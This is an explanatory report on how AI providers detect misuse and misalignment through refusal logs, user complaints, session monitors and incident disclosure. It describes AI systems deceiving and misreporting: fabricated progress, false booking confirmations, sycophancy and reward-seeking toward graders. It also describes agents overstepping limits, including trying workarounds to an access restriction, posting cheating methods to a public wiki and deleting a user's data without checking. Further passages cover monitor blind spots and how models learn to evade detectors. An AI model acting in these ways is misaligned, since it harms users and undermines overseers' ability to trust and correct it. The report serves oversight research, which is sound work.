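A person can also misuse a model extensively without meeting any refusals. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas that had talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges the company sampled. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it revealed the deception or how the studio made money.

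The formula from the invented example would give the wrong answer for a kind of misuse that the model doesn't recognise. An account with no refusals in 20 conversations would appear about 840 times less likely to belong to a misuser than before, because the formula assumes that the model refuses every misuser about 30% of the time. An empty refusal log is no evidence of innocence in this case, and a service shouldn't use it to exempt an account from other checks.

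Refusals also tend to expose the less skilled misusers. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones can make requests that look beneficial until someone considers them together. In biology, the purpose may be ambiguous even to an expert. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers on state-supported programmes studied venoms and redesigned toxins, and the biological classifier largely didn't impede them. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm.

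Some misusers stop asking because a safeguard works. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, then gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Anthropic's refusal log for Fable could record that the attempts stopped, but not that they continued on those other models.

Companies can recover some of this missing information by sharing tips. Anthropic discovered a political campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI about a banned user who had returned to its platform. OpenAI began investigating a probably Russian influence operation in Africa after a lead from Meta. These tips connect activity on different services, which no single company's refusal log can do.

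### Vetted access as a recorded exception

AI providers can reduce needless refusals by relaxing safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. This is also a bypass, but it differs greatly from a developer switching off permission prompts, because the provider grants it to a named holder for a stated purpose.

OpenAI started such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in early 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI added tiers in April, with stricter verification for more powerful tools. The highest tier gave users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks. At the time, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely.

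OpenAI's application form asks for the organisation, a primary contact, the planned use and legal attestations, and the answers become part of the customer's contract. OpenAI limits the programme to defensive work on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. OpenAI says vetted users still can't use the models to steal data, create malware or run destructive tests. It acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the page for applicants, that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

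Vetted access could make ordinary refusal logs more informative. In the invented example, professionals made up most of the flagged accounts. If 80% of those professionals moved to vetted access and dropped out of the ordinary log, the rule would flag about 1,990 accounts instead of 8,090. About 1 in 26 flagged accounts would belong to a misuser, up from 1 in 106. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a novelist or an independent researcher may not qualify for a programme aimed at companies and security practitioners.

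The provider could also use vetted accounts to measure false alarms. It could run the ordinary classifier on their requests without blocking any, record which ones the classifier would have blocked, and ask experts to judge a sample of those. If most were routine defensive work, the classifier would probably be too strict for similar users without vetted access. The result might not apply to everyone else, since vetted users ask harder questions and more often have a legitimate reason for asking. OpenAI says it expects to adjust the programme as it learns from early participants. It has also given the American and British government AI institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards.

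The stated purpose is the most useful part of the record for detecting misuse. Suppose a bank has access to a model for testing its own payment system, and its account starts probing a hospital's network. The model might not refuse, because the bank has permission for similar work. But a reviewer could notice that the target had changed and ask the named contact to explain, which is much harder with an anonymous free account.

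An account's contact may not know about the activity under review. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs. A thief who took over a vetted account would gain its permissions, so a sudden change of behavior in such an account deserves a faster response than the same change in an ordinary one.

Anthropic also wants vetted access for advanced biology. It concluded from the toxin cases that a classifier can't reliably infer a scientist's intent, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer such abilities. But knowing who someone is doesn't establish what their research is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed their work was basic or defensive, so they could have honestly signed a false attestation.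 A provider would therefore have to check the institution as well as the applicant, as Anthropic did when it noticed the military institute in the chikungunya proposal.

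## User complaints and automated review of conversations at OpenAI

A refusal usually gives a company a reason to look more closely at the user, while a user who becomes frustrated or upset gives it a reason to look at the model. OpenAI has used these user reactions to search for misalignment in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It has also built monitors that review agents' sessions whether or not anybody complained, so it is less clear what complaints add.

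### Searching for conversations that went badly

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched past conversations from users whose settings let the company improve its models with their data. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, picked out conversations in which the user's messages became more negative. The models then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything misaligned that could have caused the change, and quoted evidence from the conversation. OpenAI calls models in this role "AI judges". They also grouped the problems they found into common themes.

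The users did not have to file a complaint or override anything. Some said outright what had gone wrong, much as clinicians did in their angry comments on hospital alerts, while others only grew more discouraged as the conversation went on. The judges also found faults that the users seemed not to notice.

Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't publish the two rates behind this figure, so they could be 1% and 2% or 20% and 40%. The judges may have inflated the difference, since reading a user's angry reply may make them more likely to count a borderline answer as a breach. OpenAI could check this by asking people to label both kinds of conversation with the users' reactions hidden, although they would then miss some real faults that only the reactions reveal.

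### What a doubling is worth

In an invented example, sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations. Breaches occur in 4% of those conversations and 2% of the rest, so a million conversations contain 22,000 breaches. Someone who read only the conversations with worsening sentiment would find a breach in about one of every 25, compared with one in 45 if they chose conversations at random, which almost halves the reading needed to find each breach. But they would miss the 18,000 breaches (82%) in conversations where sentiment didn't worsen.

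When a fault is rare and serious, doubling the chance of finding it in each conversation doesn't help a human reviewer much. If the fault occurs in one in 10,000 ordinary conversations and one in 5,000 where sentiment worsens, a person reviewing only the second group, at five minutes per conversation, would still need more than 400 hours to find a case. The reviewer in the earlier coding-agent example needed about 63 hours when overrides flagged the sessions.

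A model can read far more conversations than a person can, so OpenAI has less need to narrow them down first. But users' reactions can also contain facts that appear nowhere else in the conversation, and the doubling doesn't measure this benefit.

### A macro that deleted too much

One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request could have meant clearing cells in particular columns or removing entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows, without checking which the user meant or making a backup. The user ran it and reported, with surprise and annoyance, that it had deleted all their data.

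A reviewer who read only the request and the code could easily have approved the answer, since removing rows was one reasonable interpretation of the request. The reviewer couldn't see the spreadsheet, so the user's reply was the only sign of the loss. OpenAI classed the case as a minor violation of a rule about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions, though the loss may not have been minor for the user.

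In Sheahan's other examples, the user's reaction did not always point so directly to the fault:

| What ChatGPT did | What the judge noticed in the user's messages | How well this pointed to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted there was no evidence of a recent earthquake that the user had felt | The user repeatedly questioned the answer | Directly |
| Promised to work in the background and made up its progress | Frustration after hours of waiting | Directly |
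| Guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter | Frustration when they failed | Directly, though the user was trying to evade a safeguard |
| Helped with a plan to make a girl cry | Anxiety about whether the girl would reply | Indirectly, since the advice could mainly hurt the girl |
| Polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in scams | Distress in the message itself | By luck |

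In the gift-card case, the judge classified the user as upset because of pleas written for somebody else. Sheahan calls this a "fortunate catch" and treats the case as possible misuse by the user rather than misbehavior by the model. A scammer who asked for a cheerful message and liked the result would probably have gone unnoticed. So would a user who believed a wrong answer, which is why this search can't find most of the invisible failures that Potts and Sudhof estimated.

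### Stronger judges

To compare judges, OpenAI built a test set from real conversations and people's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. Human experts labelled how serious each problem was, and the judges scored severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7. GPT-5 matched the experts more closely than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did, and o3 did better than the still older o1. Giving a judge more time to reason also helped, but less than using a stronger model.

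The models ranked in the same order on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real problems that the judge flags). The stronger judges scored higher mainly because their recall was better. Sheahan concludes that even o1, about a year old at the time, was not capable enough for this work. All three models are now well behind the best available, so current judges can probably do better.

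OpenAI can't tell from the test scores how many flags will be false alarms in real use, because the test set contained a larger share of bad behavior than ordinary conversations do. Suppose a judge catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. About 95% of its flags will be correct on a test set where half the conversations contain a problem, but only about 27% will be correct in real use if 2% of conversations do.

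OpenAI also checked whether the judges could detect known differences between its models. Without being told what to look for, the judges detected that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. OpenAI's release notes and users' comments on social media had described similar differences. The check suggests that the judges can detect common problems, but they could still miss rare ones.

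OpenAI used sentiment to choose which conversations to examine, and did not make it a target for the model to optimise. Optimising for sentiment would create other dangers.

### A monitor for every session

OpenAI automatically reviews its staff's sessions with coding agents, without waiting for a complaint. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of the end, including the agent's written reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. If something looks inconsistent with the user's intent or the company's security rules, the monitor assigns a category and severity level and alerts a human team.

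By March 2026 the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 had triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. A small team could properly investigate that many alerts, about seven a day, whereas reading even 20 million sessions at five minutes each would have taken people about 1.7 million hours. No real session had triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for the most serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming.

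The alerts also led OpenAI to fix problems. In one case, an agent tried several ways to get around an access restriction before using a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged the agent to look for workarounds, so it rewrote them. Similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop.

Employees could also report problems through internal channels. The monitor had flagged every interaction they reported, along with others that OpenAI thought would probably have gone unnoticed without it.

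### Problems that both the monitor and employees miss

Agreement with employees' reports doesn't establish how much the monitor misses. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For AI incidents, let E be the number that employees report, M the number that the monitor flags and B the number that both find. If the two methods find incidents independently, then:

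Estimated total = E × M ÷ B

When the monitor flags everything employees report, B equals E and the estimated total equals M, which would mean the monitor found every incident. But employees and the monitor probably don't find incidents independently, because obvious incidents are easier for both to find.

Suppose 1,000 real incidents occur, 100 obvious and 900 subtle. Employees report 40 of the obvious ones. The monitor flags all 100 obvious incidents and 300 subtle ones. Because the monitor flagged all 40 incidents that employees reported, the formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 400 ÷ 40 = 400 incidents. Both the monitor and the employees missed the other 600.

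The number of reports also matters, but IT Brief UK's account doesn't include it. If employees reported only 20 incidents, a monitor that misses 14% of such incidents would have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. Employees may also stop reporting incidents once they believe the monitor catches everything, and agreement could then stay at 100% because hardly anyone was checking.

OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure the monitor's miss rate with confidence on real, open-ended work. The monitor performed perfectly in a test with an agent that tried to sabotage code, but the company considered this test easier than real use in several respects. The monitor also didn't cover less than 0.1% of internal traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. That could be up to 20,000 of every 20 million sessions, and unusual setups might be more likely than standard ones to produce unusual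 behavior.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a newer system with several layers of review. The company evaluates it with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. Auditors could find some of the 600 incidents in the invented example, provided they also review sessions the monitor classified as harmless and use evidence that wasn't available to it.

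### Alerts for customers

OpenAI also monitors customers' agents that run on its Astra models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that the system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. Coverage depends on how the customer's software connects to the model:

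| Type of request | Monitored by this system | Can stop automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that lets OpenAI recognise later parts of the same conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes, and the customer can receive alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No |

An API is an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. If a company moved an application from the Chat Completions API to the Responses API, its alerts could rise from zero even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed. The coverage of the middle row is also uncertain, because OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists only the first type of request as monitored.

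A flag means somebody should review the agent's actions. It doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions or that the user broke a rule. For example, the monitor may not have information showing that the user asked the agent to delete a folder because it was a spare copy. OpenAI warns that the system can flag legitimate work and miss real problems, and it advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

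The warning may also come too late. The monitor works alongside the agent rather than approving each step in advance, so the agent may have sent the data or deleted the files before the monitor raises a concern. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo this. An alert marked as paused means only that OpenAI registered a block, so the customer has to check its own records to find out whether the agent stopped.

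Those records are also necessary because the alerts are not a full audit history. An alert first arrives as little more than an identification number, which the customer's software uses to retrieve the details. The reason given for an alert is only a category of concern, and it may be missing, including for customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from retaining their data. Customers must also set up alerts separately for each API project, and again for staff who use ChatGPT or Codex through a company workspace. If a company with five projects forgets one, its total number of alerts will be too low, with no sign of an error.

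In ChatGPT and Codex, the user can sometimes read the findings and let a paused conversation continue. This overrides the monitor, and the user knows best what the instructions meant. As with Claude Code's classifier, the monitor is probably at fault if many users overrule it on the same kind of action. On mobile, or when OpenAI doesn't retain the data, the conversation may end with no detailed explanation and no way to resume it. Analysts calculating how often users overrule the monitor should exclude those conversations, because the users couldn't overrule it.

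### Evidence from outside the monitor

People's reports can reveal a monitor's mistakes because they don't come from the monitor. OpenAI's internal monitor and the agents it reviews are both built on OpenAI's language models, so they may make the same mistakes. If both treat "delete the rows" as the obvious reading of an ambiguous request, the monitor is unlikely to flag the deletion, but the user who opens the empty spreadsheet can report it.

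The monitor also depends partly on what the agent writes while it works. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in December that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, including how much of a model's reasoning appears in writing (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about misbehavior (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). A user's complaint about a lost file is just as informative even if the agent wrote down none of its reasoning.

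But whether people report a problem depends partly on what the agent tells them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data during training. A user who receives a plausible invented figure has no reason to complain until they check it against another source. A monitor that compares the figure with the agent's search results may catch it first.

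It makes sense to keep records of both user complaints and automated reviews, and to look closely at cases where they disagree. When a confirmed complaint concerns a session that the monitor passed, the monitor missed a problem, and engineers can use that session to test its next version.

### Traces on a German wiki

In September 2026, outside researchers published evidence of misaligned OpenAI agents that they had found without relying on the company's monitor or its customers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by agents on DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone could edit. The agents used the site to share answers and ways of cheating while OpenAI was assessing them on timed tasks.

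The agents first managed to post on 24 May. In June a moderator of the wiki noticed and began deleting pages. These deletions were overrides in a broad sense, but the moderator was not a user, customer or employee of OpenAI. No customer could complain either, because the agents were working on internal tasks.

The activity was easy to recognise as abnormal because the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. On a busy site, a few thousand extra posts might have been much less noticeable. The wiki's edit history also preserved what the moderator had removed, so the researchers could reconstruct the pages without asking OpenAI for access. By contrast, according to Nolan, when outside experts examined a breach by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI set the terms of the review and limited it to roughly the week of the breach.

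The case provides more evidence about reporting than about detection. Visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. Nobody has published what alerted the staff, so it is unclear whether the internal monitor failed or whether the moderator's deletions helped. OpenAI didn't tell the public until September, after Reuters reported the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

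### Who decides what to report

OpenAI explained that it had treated the wiki activity as a research matter, like other misalignment it described in technical publications. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the day after starting its usual response process. The company's choice of category therefore affected whether outsiders heard about an incident promptly.

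Nolan reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki case. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but wouldn't say when. OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Within days, independent researchers had found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions, Fortune (2026) reported.

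On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six other cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, which the safety and alignment teams then review. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to disclose a case within six business days if it is ready, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those that involve other organisations, can take longer. An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

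OpenAI still decides which cases the public hears about, much as California's self-driving car companies decided which takeovers to report. The published cases would be easier to interpret if OpenAI also disclosed how many incidents employees flagged and how many it chose not to publish. The moderator of DseWiki was not an employee, so a procedure that begins with employees' reports also needs a way for outsiders to report incidents.

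## What happens when a model is trained on approvals and complaints

OpenAI used the reactions of ChatGPT's users to find faults. A company can also use such reactions to correct faults, by training a model with rewards for answers people like and penalties for answers they complain about. The model may then learn to draw far fewer complaints without becoming much less harmful, which would make complaints less useful for finding the remaining faults. Hospitals didn't have this problem when a hospital group used clinicians' angry comments to correct its digoxin alert, because the alert did not adapt to the comments itself.

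### Two ways to get fewer complaints

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If users supply part of the score, an answer that draws a complaint becomes less likely, but an equally bad answer keeps its score if no one complains.

Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and gets an error message that the user can't see. Suppose also that 60% of users complain if the assistant admits the failure, but only 10% complain during the conversation if it claims the flight is booked, because most believe it. If a response scores 1 for no complaint and 0 for a complaint, the honest answer averages 0.4 and the false one averages 0.9, so training favors the false one. Training can reinforce the false answer as long as the model gives it occasionally, even if the model has no intention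 to deceive.

A behavior that is rare at first may take a while to spread. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers 318 training runs, found that a behavior's initial frequency and how strongly the reward favored it together helped predict how the behavior would change during reinforcement learning. Complaints might therefore fall for good reasons early in training, as obvious faults disappear, and for worse reasons later. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, derives a similar delay from a mathematical model of AI systems that cheat on tasks.

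Now suppose that 1,000 harmful episodes lead to 500 complaints before training. After training, in the same number of conversations, 800 harmful episodes lead to 100 complaints. For simplicity, assume each complaint is about a different episode.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful episodes | 1,000 | 800 | Down 20% |
| Complaints | 500 | 100 | Down 80% |
| Harmful episodes without a complaint | 500 | 700 | Up 40% |
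| Share of harmful episodes detected | 50% | 12.5% | Down 37.5 points |

The training reduced harmful episodes, but an analyst who saw only the complaints would think the reduction was four times as large as it was. If the analyst still assumed that half of all harmful episodes draw a complaint, they would estimate 200 episodes when there were actually 800. California's self-driving car companies could lower their counts by choosing which takeovers to report, but here the complaint count is misleading even if the company reports every complaint.

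### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

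Together, the changes made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. It didn't publish a test of each change on its own, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

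Several checks before the release failed to stop it:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on stored questions | Generally good | No release test specifically tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behavior was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test |

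The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should get many of them, whether its answers are good or merely flattering. The experts' impressions were vague and hard to quantify, but the experts were judging the model against OpenAI's rules for its behavior.

The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked people who had spoken up. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also reports that users complained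 that the model was obsequious.

Users' reactions probably contributed to the fault and then helped to expose it. This may be because people rate a single answer with a click within seconds, but can use a written complaint to describe a pattern they have noticed over several days. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

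ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints in a week. At that rate, a company with 10,000 customers might have received none.

This case shows that training partly on approval can produce a fault that looks like an improvement when the company measures approval. OpenAI didn't publish the number of complaints before and after the update, so we can't tell from the case whether a smaller share of harmful answers drew complaints.

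### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the withdrawn update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published an experiment on this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, who gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the model on those ratings.

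The experiment used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the tool failed out of the user's sight, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned whether the user should make the trip.

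At first every simulated user was easy to exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated that part of the experiment with a group in which most users were sensible and rated harmful encouragement poorly. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behavior only in them. In one comparison, it gave very different advice to two users whose descriptions differed only in their character traits.

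Complaints are a poor way for a company to find this kind of fault, because the people the model harmed liked its answers and their conversations were recorded as approvals. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't help much either. Scores often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

Williams and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove training conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from learning to claim false successes, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. That may be harder to detect, because a traveller with a false confirmation will find out at the airport, while one who was talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

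The study had no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that the feedback in the risky-advice setting was unrealistic. They found similar harm in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also small and old now. The experiment is evidence that this kind of training can produce hidden harm, but weak evidence of how often that would happen in a commercial product.

Williams and colleagues studied ratings rather than overrides. Their booking setting is the closest to a permission prompt, because in both cases a person judges something they can only partly see. A coding agent trained on denials could learn to propose fewer destructive commands. It could also learn to put them in a harmlessly named script that a tired user would approve. Williams and colleagues didn't test coding agents, so the second possibility is an inference from their results.

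### Models that learn to please their grader

In the booking example, training reinforces whatever earns a good score. A more capable model might also form beliefs about what its grader wants and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that serves its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

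The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders preferred completing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

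They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Training a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

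The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication that did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained like this will become a reward-seeker.

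Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make such traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A simpler model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis.

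None of this research tested user complaints or overrides. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor of a deployed system as a possible grader, but their experiments used coding tasks and an automated grader. The results would apply to complaints only if a model treated ordinary users as graders. An agent that did so might behave better when it expected a person to check a command than when it expected nobody to look. Records of denials would then cover only the times when the agent was most careful, so a low denial rate would be weak evidence about the rest of its work.

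### When training against a detector works

A signal can remain useful after a model is trained on it. Hochberg describes an experiment by Cundy and Gleave in which training penalised language models whenever a lie detector flagged their answers. The models learned to evade an inaccurate detector and deceived in more than 85% of their answers, but they answered honestly when the detector was more accurate.

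Hochberg also reanalysed published training runs, some of which took away reward from coding models when a detector found signs of deception. Models that cheated did much better on the tests they could see than on hidden ones. This large gap appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and 13 of 90 runs with the strongest penalty. This is evidence that penalties can reduce the underlying fault, at least with a good enough detector and other suitable settings.

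User complaints are probably closer to the inaccurate detector, because most of the chat failures that Potts and Sudhof studied drew no visible reaction. More generally, Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favor rule-breaking if it still increases average reward after the penalties for getting caught.

### Keeping a signal out of training

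A company can protect a signal by using it only for detection. For example, it could train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks but keep written complaints, appeals and denials out of training.

The company needs a different kind of signal, such as the support request a traveller files from the airport, because setting aside a random tenth of users wouldn't be enough. If the model has learned to satisfy 90% of users with false booking confirmations, the same confirmations will satisfy the other 10%.

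The company must also avoid using that signal to choose between versions of the model. If it trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest complaints, it may pick the version whose faults are hardest to notice, even though it trained none of them on complaints. Hochberg therefore recommends a monitor that is not used in training or selection.

OpenAI already keeps some signals separate from the ones it trains on. Sentiment was not an optimisation target in Sheahan's study, and Hochberg says the company leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an example during training. But the separation is rarely complete. A bad answer can cause both a thumbs-down and a drop in sentiment, so training on thumbs-down clicks may change sentiment too.

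Signals can also leak into training by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which the graders could see the models' written reasoning, a mistake Anthropic has also made. Developers want to keep that reasoning out of the reward so that it stays useful for catching misbehavior.

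The main drawback is that the company gives up useful training data. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that Hochberg cites, a model trained on its monitor's verdicts was more capable early in training than one trained without them. The company can still act on the complaints it sets aside, for instance by repairing the booking tool, and such a repair doesn't teach the model to avoid complaints.

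### Measuring harm without relying on complaints

A random audit can show whether a fall in complaints is misleading. Suppose the harmful episodes in the earlier example came from 100,000 conversations in each period, so the harm rate fell from 1% to 0.8%. A random sample of 2,000 conversations after training would contain about 16 harmful episodes. If harm had fallen by 80%, as complaints did, the sample would contain about 4. At five minutes per conversation, reviewers could check the sample in about 170 hours.

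Measuring the actual improvement would take much longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8% at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers would need to read about 35,000 conversations from each period, which would take more than 5,800 hours in total. If the harm were a hundred times rarer, even the quick check would require 200,000 conversations.

The audit should also count how many of the harmful episodes led to a complaint. In samples of 2,000, reviewers would expect to find complaints in 10 of 20 harmful episodes before training and 2 of 16 afterwards. If the true share hadn't changed, chance would produce a drop at least that large only about one time in 50. The company would then know that complaints had become worse at detecting harm, which it couldn't learn from the number of complaints alone.

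Reviewers can't rely on the conversation alone, because a false booking confirmation reads just like a true one. They need evidence that the model's wording can't affect, such as the airline's booking records. For a coding agent, they could compare its report of success with the results of tests it has never seen. This works well for harms that leave a trace in another system, but badly for harmful advice, where the reviewer has to judge the conversation and may have no way to learn what the user did next.

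Language models could do some of the reviewing, but Williams and colleagues found that model judges recognised overt harm and sometimes missed subtle steering. Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the independent monitor is better at catching hidden faults, a growing gap between their results is a sign that the model has learned to evade the training monitor. The test depends on carefully measuring both monitors' error rates, and it fails if the same tricks work on both.

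Random samples can also miss harm that falls on a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 100 users has about a 13% chance of including none of them, and larger samples will still contain few. The company could review more conversations with vulnerable users, but to identify those users it would have to collect or infer sensitive facts about them.

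## Privacy and the legal duty to keep records

Most of the checks described so far work better with more personal data. A reviewer can't judge a denied command unless the log contains it, and a service must link refusals to an account to spot a pattern in them. But this data can harm the people it describes, and a company that stores it may have to hand it to a court or the police.

### Whom a record exposes

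Someone who asks a chat model about a dangerous dose and gets a refusal may try again and explain that they are a nurse, or that their father has just taken the pills. People add personal details to show that a request is legitimate. The retries most useful to an analyst are therefore often more private than the original request.

Users may also not expect a person to read their conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The case is new and the allegations are unproven, but any company that asks people to check its automated judges has to show them private conversations.

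Override records also reveal personal information about employees. The log of drug alerts that Slight and colleagues studied listed each prescriber's age, sex and experience next to the override. A manager could easily mistake a count of overrides for a measure of performance, even though a doctor with sicker patients will see more alerts and so may override more of them.

The text also includes information about people who never used the system. A clinician's comment describes a patient, a report to a child-welfare hotline names relatives, and a command may contain a colleague's password. These people usually don't know the record exists, so they can't object.

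Deleting names from the records doesn't always make them anonymous. If only one developer on a team works on Saturdays, an entry showing that a user refused a command on a Saturday identifies that developer.

### How monitoring changes what people record

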